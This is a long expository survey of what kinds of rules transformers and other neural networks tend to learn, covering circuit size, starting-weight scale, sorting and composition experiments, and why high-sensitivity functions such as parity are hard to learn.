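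Some functions with short programs need large circuits, but any function with a small circuit has a fairly short program, because a list of the circuit's gates is itself a description of the function. For a circuit with 100 gates and 10 input bits, each gate takes about 14 bits to specify where its two inputs come from and up to 4 bits to specify its type. The whole list is about 1,800 bits long, plus a fixed program to evaluate it.

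A transformer that answers in a single pass cannot loop, so it has to fit the work of analysing a sentence into a fixed number of layers. The length of a grammar does not include that work. One way to bring description length closer to what the network can do is to measure the length of programs written in a transformer's own operations.

### Choosing a rule within one input

All the preferences discussed so far form during training. A trained transformer can also choose between rules while it reads an input, with its weights fixed. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences from two kinds of source: simple ones, where each symbol depends only on the previous one, and complex ones, where it depends on the previous three. Any simple source can also be described as a complex one, so a transformer could treat every sequence as complex.

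The trained transformers did not do this. On new sequences from a simple source, their predictions matched the statistics of single preceding symbols, and on complex sequences they matched the statistics of preceding triples. Deora and colleagues found the same preference in a regression task where the last 10 of 20 input features sometimes had no effect. With between 10 and 19 examples, a formula with 10 features and one with 20 can both fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions were closer to those of the 10-feature formula.

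They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, the log probability under sources that depend on the previous s symbols is roughly

log probability ≈ fit to the sequence − ½ × V^s × (V − 1) × log T

With three symbols, the penalty is 3 log T for the simple kind of source and 27 log T for the complex kind. If a simple source produced the sequence, both kinds fit it about equally well, so the smaller penalty favours the simple kind. If a complex source produced it, the complex kind's better fit outweighs its larger penalty once the sequence is long enough.

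This penalty comes from the training data, in which half of the sequences had simple sources, and does not require a bias towards simple functions in gradient descent. The complex sources spread their probability over many more possible patterns, so a given simple-looking sequence is less likely to have come from one of them. A transformer that predicts its training data well will reflect this difference. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on complex sources, the penalty disappeared, and the transformers used the more complicated statistics even on simple sequences.

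GPT-4 also received strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits". On a new string where the two rules disagreed, it tended to answer with the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers matched that rule more often. Copying is simpler than majority by gate count, formula length and DNF length, so the test cannot distinguish between those measures. GPT-4 may also have learned from its training text that simple patterns are common, in which case its answers are weak evidence of which circuits gradient descent tends to build.

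## Starting weights and the order in which parts are learned

Gate counts, the LLC and description length are all used to compare finished solutions. A rival to the smallest-circuit hypothesis is that the solution a network learns depends on the order in which gradient descent finds its parts. In this account, training builds the network from whichever parts lower the loss soonest, so it can end up with many easily learned parts even when one smaller algorithm would do the same job.

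### Two easy parts or one compact algorithm

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post about research from the summer of 2023, argues this using an example with two circuits. Each circuit needs ten correct weights and lowers the loss even without the other. A competing algorithm reaches the same loss, but only once all its weights are correct.

Suppose each weight has two possible values and training tries values at random. Finding the ten correct weights for one circuit takes 2^10 = 1,024 tries on average. The network keeps the first circuit once it is found, so finding both circuits takes about 2,048 tries.

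| Solution | Weights that must be right | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits, found one after the other | 20 | 2,048 |
| One algorithm that helps only when complete | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A smaller algorithm of the same kind | 15 | 32,768 |
| A much smaller one | 10 | 1,024 |

The algorithm with 15 weights is smaller than the pair of circuits but takes 16 times as long to find. It would be found first only if it had ten weights or fewer.

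Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss rather than guessing at random, so the argument applies only where a partly built algorithm gives it no useful slope. According to the post, how hard a circuit is to learn depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as the number of weights. Still, the argument fits the slow growth of generalising circuits in grokking, since memorising one more training answer lowers the loss immediately.

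The post predicts that a network will learn two solutions side by side if they are about equally hard. The test used images that combine a handwritten digit with a second pattern, either of which is enough to give the right label. The two tasks were designed to have roughly the same effective number of parameters, on the order of 100. The network learned to use both features at similar rates.

The researchers then moved the weights in a direction that preserved the digit circuit and disabled the pattern circuit. The loss rose, although they had expected it to stay flat because the digit alone gives the answer. The pattern circuit had therefore still been useful. Suppose each circuit assigns all probability to the correct label on about 90% of the images and spreads it evenly over ten labels on the rest. One circuit alone then has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the hard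 images for one circuit are independent of those for the other, only 1% are hard for both, and the loss with both circuits falls to about 0.023. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss further by adding the second circuit after it has learned the first.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the smallest-circuit hypothesis because two circuits fit the data better than one, and the hypothesis concerns solutions that fit equally well. Given enough images, the shortest description of the data would also include the second circuit.

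The paper also reports a result that doesn't fit its own explanation. If training found parts one at a time by greedy search, circuits should form at separate, random moments. In the paper's modular addition network, however, the circuits for different frequencies often formed in groups of two or three at almost the same time.

### Two ways to sort a list

A cleaner test needs a task that a small part of the network can solve alone. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on tasks that a single attention layer can do. In the main task, the network reads a list of distinct whole numbers and writes them out from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the next larger number in the list, so with 7, 3, 12, it must find 7 after writing 3.

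The networks had one attention head per layer and no information about position. The researchers mostly trained them on lists of 16 numbers, until the loss was close to zero. They then removed the second attention layer from each trained network and checked whether it could still sort whole lists. Accuracy almost always either stayed at 100% or fell to around zero. Removing the first attention layer always reduced accuracy to zero.

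Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that still work after the removal single-stage and the others two-stage. Both kinds sort lists of the training length perfectly. The two-stage solution, which uses more of the network, generalises better. On longer lists, it still sorts almost perfectly, while the single-stage solution fails.

### Why longer lists separate the two

Gatmiry and colleagues' explanation depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 4 for a list of 64. A list of all 256 numbers has only gaps of 1. Long lists therefore have to contain small gaps, which are rare in training.

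In a single-stage network, attention spreads over several numbers just above the current one, and the later layers seem to pick out the right one. This works when those numbers are far apart but fails on a list of consecutive numbers, even a short one.

In two-stage networks, the two attention layers appear to handle different gap sizes. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most of these networks could still take a step of size 1 but could no longer sort a random list. The second layer mattered more for larger steps. Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this by forcing one attention layer at a time to point at a wrong number. At large gaps, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the answer, while redirecting the first layer's direct output had almost no effect.

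At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to give the second layer an upper limit, and the second layer then attends mainly to numbers between the current number and that limit. The second layer attends most strongly to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. The first layer also attends to fewer candidates in two-stage networks than in single-stage networks (about 3 versus almost 9 on lists eight times the training length).

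The training data affect how well single-stage networks handle small gaps between numbers. Networks trained on lists of 64 numbers sorted consecutive numbers perfectly, so those trained on short lists fail partly because they saw too few small gaps.

### The reverse result for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated the experiment on two related tasks. In one, the network finds the smallest number in a list that may contain duplicates. In the other, it makes change greedily, by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the remainders are 6, 1 and 0.

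| Task | Effect of removing the second attention layer | Better on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Accuracy stays perfect or collapses | Two-stage |
| Finding the minimum | Some networks are unaffected and others fail | Single-stage |
| Making change | Wide range of effects | Networks that rely more on the second layer, with a weaker link |

For minimum-finding, two-stage networks do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which becomes common in longer lists. Single-stage networks handle these lists better but do worse with duplicates. In both sorting and minimum-finding, how well a solution works on longer lists depends on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common as lists grow, and this can't be determined just from knowing which solution is simpler.

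The link between stages and generalisation also depends on the architecture. In one set of runs with two attention heads per layer, every network learned a single-stage solution and sorted long lists. One-layer networks with two heads did the same. The single-stage solution fails on long lists only when it has to rely on one head.

"Simpler" here means using fewer attention layers. Gatmiry and colleagues did not compare the gate counts or parameter norms that the two solutions need. A single attention layer that can separate close numbers might need larger weights than two layers together, in which case layer count and parameter norm would rank the solutions in opposite orders.

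### Steering with the starting weights

When the data order was fixed, the random starting weights determined which solution a sorting network learned. The researchers could also control the outcome by making one layer's starting weights slightly larger than the other's. They trained 100 networks in each condition and measured the scale of the starting weights by their standard deviation.

| Scale in layer 1 | Scale in layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
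|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients early on and develops useful structure first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has started to help, little training loss remains for the second layer to reduce. In single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network predicts, as expected if that layer had never been useful.

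This is close to the low-hanging fruit argument, which doesn't fully explain the effect of the starting scale. When both layers had the same very small scale, about half the networks became two-stage. At very large scales, almost all became single-stage. In between, the proportion varied with no clear pattern.

Harder tasks also made two-stage networks more common. Nearly all the networks were single-stage when the numbers ran up to 64, but most were two-stage when they ran up to 512. Widening the network had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, the two-stage share fell from 100% to zero as the residual stream grew from 32 to 80 values per position. The researchers suggest that a wider network can distinguish numbers using smaller weights, which training reaches more easily from small starting weights. If so, the outcome depends on both the size of the required weights and their distance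 from the starting weights.

Deeper networks usually used more layers than they needed. None of 50 four-layer networks with equal starting scales could sort using only its first attention layer. When the researchers halved the starting scale of the other three layers, 14 of the 50 could.

### Combining operations or memorising pairs

In sorting, the relative scale of the two layers determines which solution the network learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead varied the scale of the whole network in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (NeurIPS 2024). Their task combines four operations, each with its own symbol: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. The network receives a number followed by two symbols and has to apply both operations. For example, 50 followed by the symbols for "add 5" and "add 1" should give 56.

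There are 16 ordered pairs of symbols. The researchers trained on correct answers for 14 of them. For "subtract 2, subtract 8" they deliberately trained on a wrong answer, subtracting 6 instead of 10. They left out the same pair in reverse order, "subtract 8, subtract 2", and used it as the test. On this pair, two rules disagree:

- A network that has learned the separate operations will subtract 10, turning 50 into 40.
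- A network that treats a pair and its reverse as the same will subtract 6, turning 50 into 44.

Small starting weights tended to produce the first answer and larger ones the second. With still larger weights, deep networks did badly on new numbers, even for pairs from the training set. For each rule, the researchers reported the best accuracy from nine learning rates, averaged over three random seeds. Their results therefore show which rule a starting scale can produce, but are less informative about how often it does.

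The smallest-circuit hypothesis plausibly predicts that a network will learn the first rule, which needs four operations and one exception, rather than the second, which needs ten separate mappings because 16 ordered pairs make ten pairs when order doesn't matter. Networks with small starting weights learn the first rule. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a network has to build up its weights gradually, and that learning four operations takes the least work. A network with large starting weights can fit the data with only minor changes to them, much as in the lazy training that Kumar and colleagues described.

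For this task, the order of learning may explain why training finds a small solution. When the weights start near zero, each reusable operation lowers the loss on many pairs at once, so the easiest part to learn is also part of the most compact rule.

### What "complexity" meant in these experiments

Zhang and colleagues looked for condensation, where neurons' incoming weights point in similar directions, instead of counting gates. Neurons that share a direction compute similar things, so a network with many of them behaves like a smaller one. In the networks that combined operations, the weights in the first layer's query matrix had condensed into a few directions, but the networks that treated reversed pairs as equal showed no obvious condensation.

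Networks that combined operations had number embeddings arranged in order, at intervals of 3 and 4. Those intervals are enough to build the differences between the four operations. The other networks had no such arrangement.

A sequel by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, varied weight decay as well and added a numerical measure, the stable rank of a weight matrix:

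stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts in each independent direction. If there are four and all equal 2, their squares sum to 16, and dividing by the largest square, 4, gives a stable rank of 4. If one equals 2 and the other three equal 0.2, the stable rank is about 1.03, because nearly all of the sum comes from one direction.

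This time the researchers used GPT-2, an older language-model architecture, and left out both orders of the test pair. They set the standard deviation of the starting weights to d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. The table shows three settings of γ from the study and the standard deviation each gives for a layer with 100 inputs.

| γ | Standard deviation | New examples of trained pairs | Pairs left out of training |
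|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Good | Poor |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | Good | Good |

Stronger weight decay also helped networks do well on pairs they hadn't been trained on. The stable rank of the first layer's query weights fell with each successive kind of solution and was lowest in the networks that generalised best.

The researchers tested whether these networks applied one operation at a time by hiding the second symbol from the computation. In networks that generalised to untrained pairs, "30, add 5" and "37, subtract 2" then produced similar internal signals, as expected if the network had already computed 35 in both cases. The signals were mostly unrelated in networks that handled only trained pairs.

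The masking test is good evidence that the learned algorithms differ. The complexity measures are harder to interpret, because a network that starts with large random weights may keep much of that randomness after training. The remaining randomness raises the stable rank and hides condensation whether or not the learned circuit uses it. Small starting weights could therefore produce both low complexity and good generalisation, without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues present the causal role of low complexity only as a hypothesis.

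The benefit of small starting weights extended to more realistic tasks. When networks added numbers below 1,000, small starting weights or strong weight decay generally helped them with sums in a range left out of training. GPT-2 networks with smaller starting weights also predicted text and code better after training on 40 billion tokens. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applies the same two controls, starting weight size and weight decay, to language model pre-training.

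### When weight decay acts

Smaller starting weights do not always help. The preprint *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) used a similar task with 16 possible inputs and eight operations, each a random rearrangement of the inputs. Ali trained networks on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and tested them on the other 19. Moderate starting weights worked best. With a scale of 1.1, all 12 networks reached at least 84% accuracy on the untrained pairs, but with a scale of 0.5, only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%.

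Ali also applied weight decay for only a quarter of training, at four times the usual strength to keep the total the same. When it was applied in the middle of training, accuracy on untrained pairs was 93%, about the same as the 91% from weaker decay throughout. Accuracy stayed at around 15%, close to chance, when it was applied in the first or last quarter.

The boundary was sharp. Average accuracy was 15% when the period started at step 0, 61% when it started at step 100, and 93% when it started at step 400. These averages come from three random seeds, so the jump may come from just one or two networks switching solutions.

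In a simplified mathematical model, Ali finds that the circuit for combining operations grows at a rate proportional to the square of the starting scale, while the memorising circuit's growth doesn't depend on that scale. Halving the starting scale would make the combining circuit grow a quarter as fast. A network could then run out of training time before this circuit forms, which might explain the failures at small scales.

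The circuits for the task are the same size whether weight decay starts at step 0 or step 400, so no measure of the finished rule can account for these results. But the effect isn't general. On modular addition, well-chosen constant weight decay led to grokking five times faster than decay limited to one period. The experiments also used only 720 training examples.

### Shortcuts through a long computation

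In the experiments above, the researchers identified the competing solutions by studying trained networks. Another approach is to construct a solution by hand and test whether training produces it. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) did this for automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol. For example, an automaton for parity has two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

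The obvious algorithm updates the state once per symbol, so a transformer that makes one update per layer would need 100 layers for 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that much shallower solutions always exist. The network can track what each symbol does to every possible state, combine these effects in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until it has covered all 100 symbols, which takes seven rounds. Some automata allow even shallower solutions. For parity, one layer can count the ones by averaging over the input and then work out whether the count is odd.

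Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The best run is weak evidence of how a typical run performs, and they report that training was unstable.

At length 100, the learned solutions were nearly right and the hand-built ones are exactly right, but the difference grew on unfamiliar inputs. A random sequence of 100 bits nearly always contains between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts them gets little practice in classifying counts such as 20 or 90 as odd or even. The parity networks made more mistakes on unusual counts, and their accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. When the researchers trained transformers to write down the state after every symbol and to attend mostly to recent symbols, the networks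 learned the step-by-step solution and stayed accurate on both unusual counts and longer sequences.

These shortcuts are parallel, which fits the low-hanging fruit post's prediction that networks tend to learn parallel parts rather than deep algorithms. The evidence is weak, though, because a 16-layer network has too few layers to make 100 updates one after another. Liu and colleagues also do not claim that their networks learned the particular shortcuts they constructed. They examined only a few networks and found some matching attention patterns.

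### Majority without the obvious solution

A 2026 experiment on the majority rule compares a hand-built solution with the learned one more directly, but its results come from a single forum report and need independent confirmation. The network had one attention head, represented each token by a single number, and averaged the outputs from all positions to produce its answer.

Theorists had already built a solution for this kind of network by setting the query and key weights to zero, which makes every position attend equally to all the others. The network then averages the input bits and compares the average with one half. Training with the Adam optimiser on sequences of 11 bits never produced this solution in ten runs. In every run, each position instead attended about three times as strongly to a token with its own value as to one with the other value. The networks still got every test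 sequence of 301 bits right.

The learned solution looks more complicated because it uses weights that could be zero, but it makes close votes easier to decide by moving the average further from one half. Suppose six of the 11 bits are ones. With equal attention, the average is 0.545. With a preference of three to one, positions that hold a 1 produce 0.783 and those that hold a 0 produce 0.286, so the overall average is 0.557, about 25% further from one half. For close votes, a preference of three to one increases this distance the most. Training may therefore have found the solution with the larger margin, as in the modular addition networks that use more frequencies than they need.

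The optimiser also mattered. Plain SGD did no better than chance in the same small network. AdamW succeeded there but failed in six of ten runs when the network used 1,024 numbers to represent each token. The wider network can also implement the simple solution, so its failures must come from how training searches for it.

### What each hypothesis can say about the random seed

A rule's circuit complexity is the same for every random seed, so the smallest-circuit hypothesis can allow for chance only by saying that size influences the odds of each rule being learned. At equal starting scales, the odds in favour of a single-stage sorting network were 74 to 26. Adding 0.003 to one layer's starting scale raised the chance of the alternative from 26% to 100% without changing the size of any circuit, so the size of the smallest circuit cannot have determined the outcome in those networks.

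A defender of the hypothesis could fall back on the condition from the reply to Skalse's conjecture, that the relevant circuit is the smallest one training can find. The starting weights would then help determine which circuits training can find. This would make the hypothesis compatible with the sorting results, but gate counts alone would no longer be enough to predict a network's rule.

The greedy view explains differences between seeds more naturally. Different starting weights give different parts a head start, and an early part may remain after the network has learned something better, as the First-Symbol circuit seems to have done in some of the parentheses networks. However, the view doesn't predict which part will lower the loss soonest. For sorting, it explains why a larger second layer leads to two stages, but not why equal scales give a share of 26%, or why that share rises and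 falls as both scales increase.

This explanation also does not easily account for changes that happen after the training loss is already low. In ungrokking, the network returns to memorising without an easy reduction in training loss to drive the change, so the explanation also has to include the size of the weights each circuit needs.

Using the greedy view to forecast individual runs would make it easier to test. For the sorting task, a researcher could measure the gradients in both layers during the first few hundred steps and use them to predict which networks will become two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues list reliable early prediction as an open question.

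## Sensitivity to input changes: why parity is small but hard to learn

In the sorting experiments, training could readily find either of two solutions, and the starting weights determined which one it found. By contrast, transformers often fail to learn parity on long strings, even though it has one of the smallest possible circuits.

The usual explanation for why parity is hard to learn is its sensitivity to input changes. A rule's sensitivity on one input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs.

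### Parity and majority on 21 bits

The parity of 21 bits can be computed with 20 two-input XOR gates. No rule that depends on all 21 bits can use fewer two-input gates, because each gate combines two signals into one. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is 21, the highest possible.

The majority rule outputs 1 when at least 11 of the 21 bits are ones. Flipping a bit changes the answer only if the other 20 bits contain exactly ten ones. That happens in 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible cases, a probability of 0.176. The average sensitivity is therefore 21 × 0.176, or about 3.7.

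Majority needs more than 20 gates. A 20-gate circuit would have to use each bit exactly once. Fixing nine bits at 1 and nine at 0 would then leave a two-gate circuit for the majority of the other three bits, but three-bit majority needs four gates. A circuit that counts the ones with binary adders and compares the total with 11 has 88 gates, though a smaller one may exist.

| Rule on 21 bits | Two-input gates | Average sensitivity |
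|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 20 | 21 |
| Majority | More than 20, at most 88 | 3.7 |
| Typical random rule | On the order of 100,000 | 10.5 |

Parity needs fewer gates than majority but is more sensitive to input changes, so the two measures disagree about which is simpler. Parity is twice as sensitive as a typical random rule. The three-bit example does not show this disagreement because copying is simpler than parity by both measures.

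### Transformers lean towards low sensitivity

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs. They divided average sensitivity by the number of bits, which gives 1 for parity and about 0.5 for a random rule.

They first drew each network's weights uniformly between −10 and 10 and measured its sensitivity, mostly on strings of 20 bits. The transformers were heavily skewed towards very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were more sensitive, but less so than random rules. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

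The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose gradually during training, so the networks learned less sensitive rules first. Once they had fitted every label, the transformers were still less sensitive than the LSTMs. This difference did not appear at the end of training on two sets of text labelled by sentiment.

Two parity tasks on 40-bit strings, each with 30,000 training examples, gave opposite results for the two architectures:

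| Task | XOR gates | Average sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 39 | 40 | Struggled to fit the data | Generalised well |
| Parity of four particular bits | 3 | 4 | Generalised well | Memorised the training data |

The transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They answered new strings perfectly, and their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, although some runs later memorised the wrong labels.

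Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain this success, and a comparison with a lookup table supports them. The transformers needed as few as 2,500 examples. A table that stores those 2,500 answers and outputs 0 for every other string has an average sensitivity of almost zero, because nearly all of the 2^40 strings lie outside it. Minimising average sensitivity would therefore favour the table over the four-bit parity, whereas minimising circuit size would favour the parity, which needs only three gates. A defender of sensitivity could instead use the maximum over all inputs, which favours the parity because flipping any of the 40 bits changes the table's output on most of the stored strings whose answer is 1. The prediction therefore depends on the measure of sensitivity, just as it can depend on the measure of circuit size.

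Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that each architecture may suit a different kind of task. An automaton needs only two states to compute the parity of a whole string, but it needs more to compute the parity of four particular positions. For LSTMs, which work much like automata, gate count and sensitivity both wrongly rank whole-string parity as the harder task to learn.

### Why sensitive rules are fragile in a transformer

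In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty to attention, which averages over positions. If attention spreads over n bits, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to reverse its answer in response to that small change.

It can magnify the movement with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a signal by its standard deviation. The less the signal varies, the more this division magnifies it. Hahn and Rofin prove that

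C × (average squared magnification) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

where S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, S equals n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √n and either the weights or the magnification must grow with it. For majority, S grows only as √n, so the bound requires no such growth.

Strong magnification makes a network fragile to small changes in its weights. Suppose a signal has a standard deviation of 0.001, so layer normalisation multiplies it by 1,000. If a small weight change adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.01, the multiplier falls to about 100, and the difference that determined the parity shrinks to a tenth of its former size.

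The main theorem turns this into a statement about the loss around a solution. If a transformer answers +1 or −1 and all its weights are given a tiny random change, the average squared change in its output is at least about S/n, provided the transformer is sufficiently wide and the strings are long enough. For parity, S/n is 1, which is the average squared change that would result from replacing every answer with 0. For majority, S/n approaches zero as strings get longer, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

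A transformer that computes parity on long strings is therefore at a sharp minimum of the loss, and nearby weight settings compute much less sensitive rules. Such transformers fill only a small share of the weight space, which would explain why random weights rarely produce sensitive rules. Parity has a small circuit, so a small circuit does not guarantee that a large share of weight settings will compute the rule.

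Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training ten transformers for each rule and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and the magnification rose to compensate.

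They also trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random rules. Judged by their answers on all 1,024 strings, the networks learned rules that were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers trained on every string reached flatter minima for the less sensitive rules, as the theory predicts.

The theorem describes the limit of very long strings, so it does not establish how hard parity is at 21 bits. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and it concerns the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes.

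### Representing a rule and learning it

Before this work, theorists had mostly asked whether a transformer can represent parity. Hahn and Rofin describe a hand-built transformer from Chiang and Cholak (2022) that computes parity at any length. Training did not produce that solution, and a small change to one of its parameters raised the loss sharply.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can exactly represent the parity of k secret positions in a string of n bits. They also prove that if the network is too small to store much about its examples and sees each one only a few times, the number of examples it needs to do better than chance grows exponentially with k, even though each extra secret bit adds only one XOR gate.

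When the training data includes intermediate steps, the transformer writes out the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on. The number of examples it needs then grows almost in proportion to n. Each answer depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next secret bit, so each step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with these steps even at about 300 bits.

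Wen and colleagues confirmed the difference on strings of 30 bits, though repeated passes over the same examples helped the transformers without intermediate steps. Although parity is hard to learn, the best transformers in Liu and colleagues' automata experiments learned it on sequences of 100 bits.

### Polynomial degree and frozen bits

A related measure also makes predictions about out-of-distribution inputs. If each bit is +1 or −1, any Boolean rule can be written as a sum of products of bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The rule's degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Parity is a single product of all the bits, so its degree is n. The majority of three bits is

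½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

which has degree 3. Multiplying each squared coefficient by the number of bits in its product and adding the results gives the average sensitivity. For this majority rule, that is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5.

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) proposed that gradient descent favours low-degree solutions. They tested this by freezing one bit at +1 throughout training. In one example, the right answer is x₂x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise. If x₂ is always +1 in training, x₂x₃ equals x₃, which has the lower degree, so the network should learn to ignore x₂. When x₂ is −1 after training, the network should be wrong whenever x₁ is +1, which is half the time.

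In general, the predicted error rate on the unseen value equals the frozen bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping the bit changes the right answer. Abbe and colleagues proved this for linear models, and their experiments with transformers and fully connected networks followed the prediction closely.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extended the prediction to missing combinations of bits. Suppose three voters decide by majority, and the first two never both vote −1 in training. The lowest-degree solution that fits is

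½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

If the first two both vote −1 and the third votes +1, this gives +1 although the majority is −1. The evidence that transformers prefer such solutions is experimental. The researchers proved the preference only for simpler models, and it weakens with very large learning rates or in some other architectures.

Circuit size predicts the same mistakes in both examples. In the first, ignoring x₂ cuts the rule from four gates to two. In the second, with +1 as "true", the voting solution gives the same answers as "x₃ OR (x₁ AND x₂)", which has two gates, while majority has four. Description length might predict a different solution in the first example. Abbe and colleagues point out that the original rule may be easier to describe, because it always takes the parity of two neighbouring bits.

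### When noise makes a simpler rule fit better

A preference for simple rules helps when some labels are wrong, but it can hurt when the labels are right and the input bits contain errors. Suppose the true rule is "a AND b", and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3 after the label is set. When the noisy string is 11, the chance that both original bits were ones is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 0 is the better guess. The best predictor on noisy strings therefore always answers 0. It has sensitivity 0 and is wrong 25% of the time, while "a AND b" has sensitivity 1 and is wrong 25.5% of the time.

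Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, a study from February, show that this happens for most rules. For a random rule on many bits, the average sensitivity of the best predictor is about

(n/π) × arccos(2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²))

where p is the probability of a flip. With 20 bits, the formula gives 10 without noise, 8.6 at p = 0.1 and 4.8 at p = 0.3.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best way to predict either function from noisy bits is to apply the function itself to them. Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on noisy strings for each task and noise level. For majorities of three or five bits, they used 2,000 training examples and tested the networks on new strings with the same noise. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the best possible accuracy.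 For the parity of four bits out of 20, they tested the networks on clean strings. Both architectures often failed, but only transformers learned the rule from noisy strings.

The researchers then generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on a few bits. The transformers' accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible, but they recovered the true rule only when it nearly matched the best predictor for noisy strings. This alone is weak evidence of a simplicity bias, since any learner that minimises error on noisy strings should learn that predictor instead of the true rule when the two differ.

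To isolate the bias, Peters and colleagues chose a rule that does almost as well on noisy strings as a much less sensitive alternative. The transformers converged on the alternative, while the LSTMs overfitted the training data. When the researchers added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the transformers' preference for simple rules had held them back. It does not show that sensitivity is the right measure of simplicity, because a gate count might also rank the alternative as simpler, just as it ranks "always 0" as simpler than "a AND b".

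### Eight gates or 2,400 memorised answers

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks in more than 50,000 training runs. In the basic task, the label is the parity of half the bits in a string, and the network has to learn which half. Each network trained for 10,000 steps.

With 8,000 examples, both architectures reliably learned the task for strings of 16 bits, which takes seven XOR gates. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected networks learned the task for 22 bits, but the transformers did worse. The table shows the transformers' accuracy on 18 bits, where the rule needs eight XOR gates and chance is 50%. In the last column, the number of training steps rose in proportion to the number of examples.

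| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

The failure at 80,000 examples was a matter of speed, because training for enough extra steps fixed it. The failure at 2,400 is harder to reconcile with the smallest-circuit hypothesis. The transformers fitted nearly all the training answers without learning the rule. But 2,400 random examples are more than enough to rule out every other circuit with eight or fewer gates, so a learner that looked for the smallest circuit would almost certainly have found the parity.

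Paren also flipped up to 40% of the labels. For parity, this has the same effect as noise in the input bits. For example, flipping each of four bits with probability 0.1 makes the label disagree with the noisy string's parity 29.5% of the time. The transformers were less affected by wrong labels than the fully connected networks were, but more affected by longer strings.

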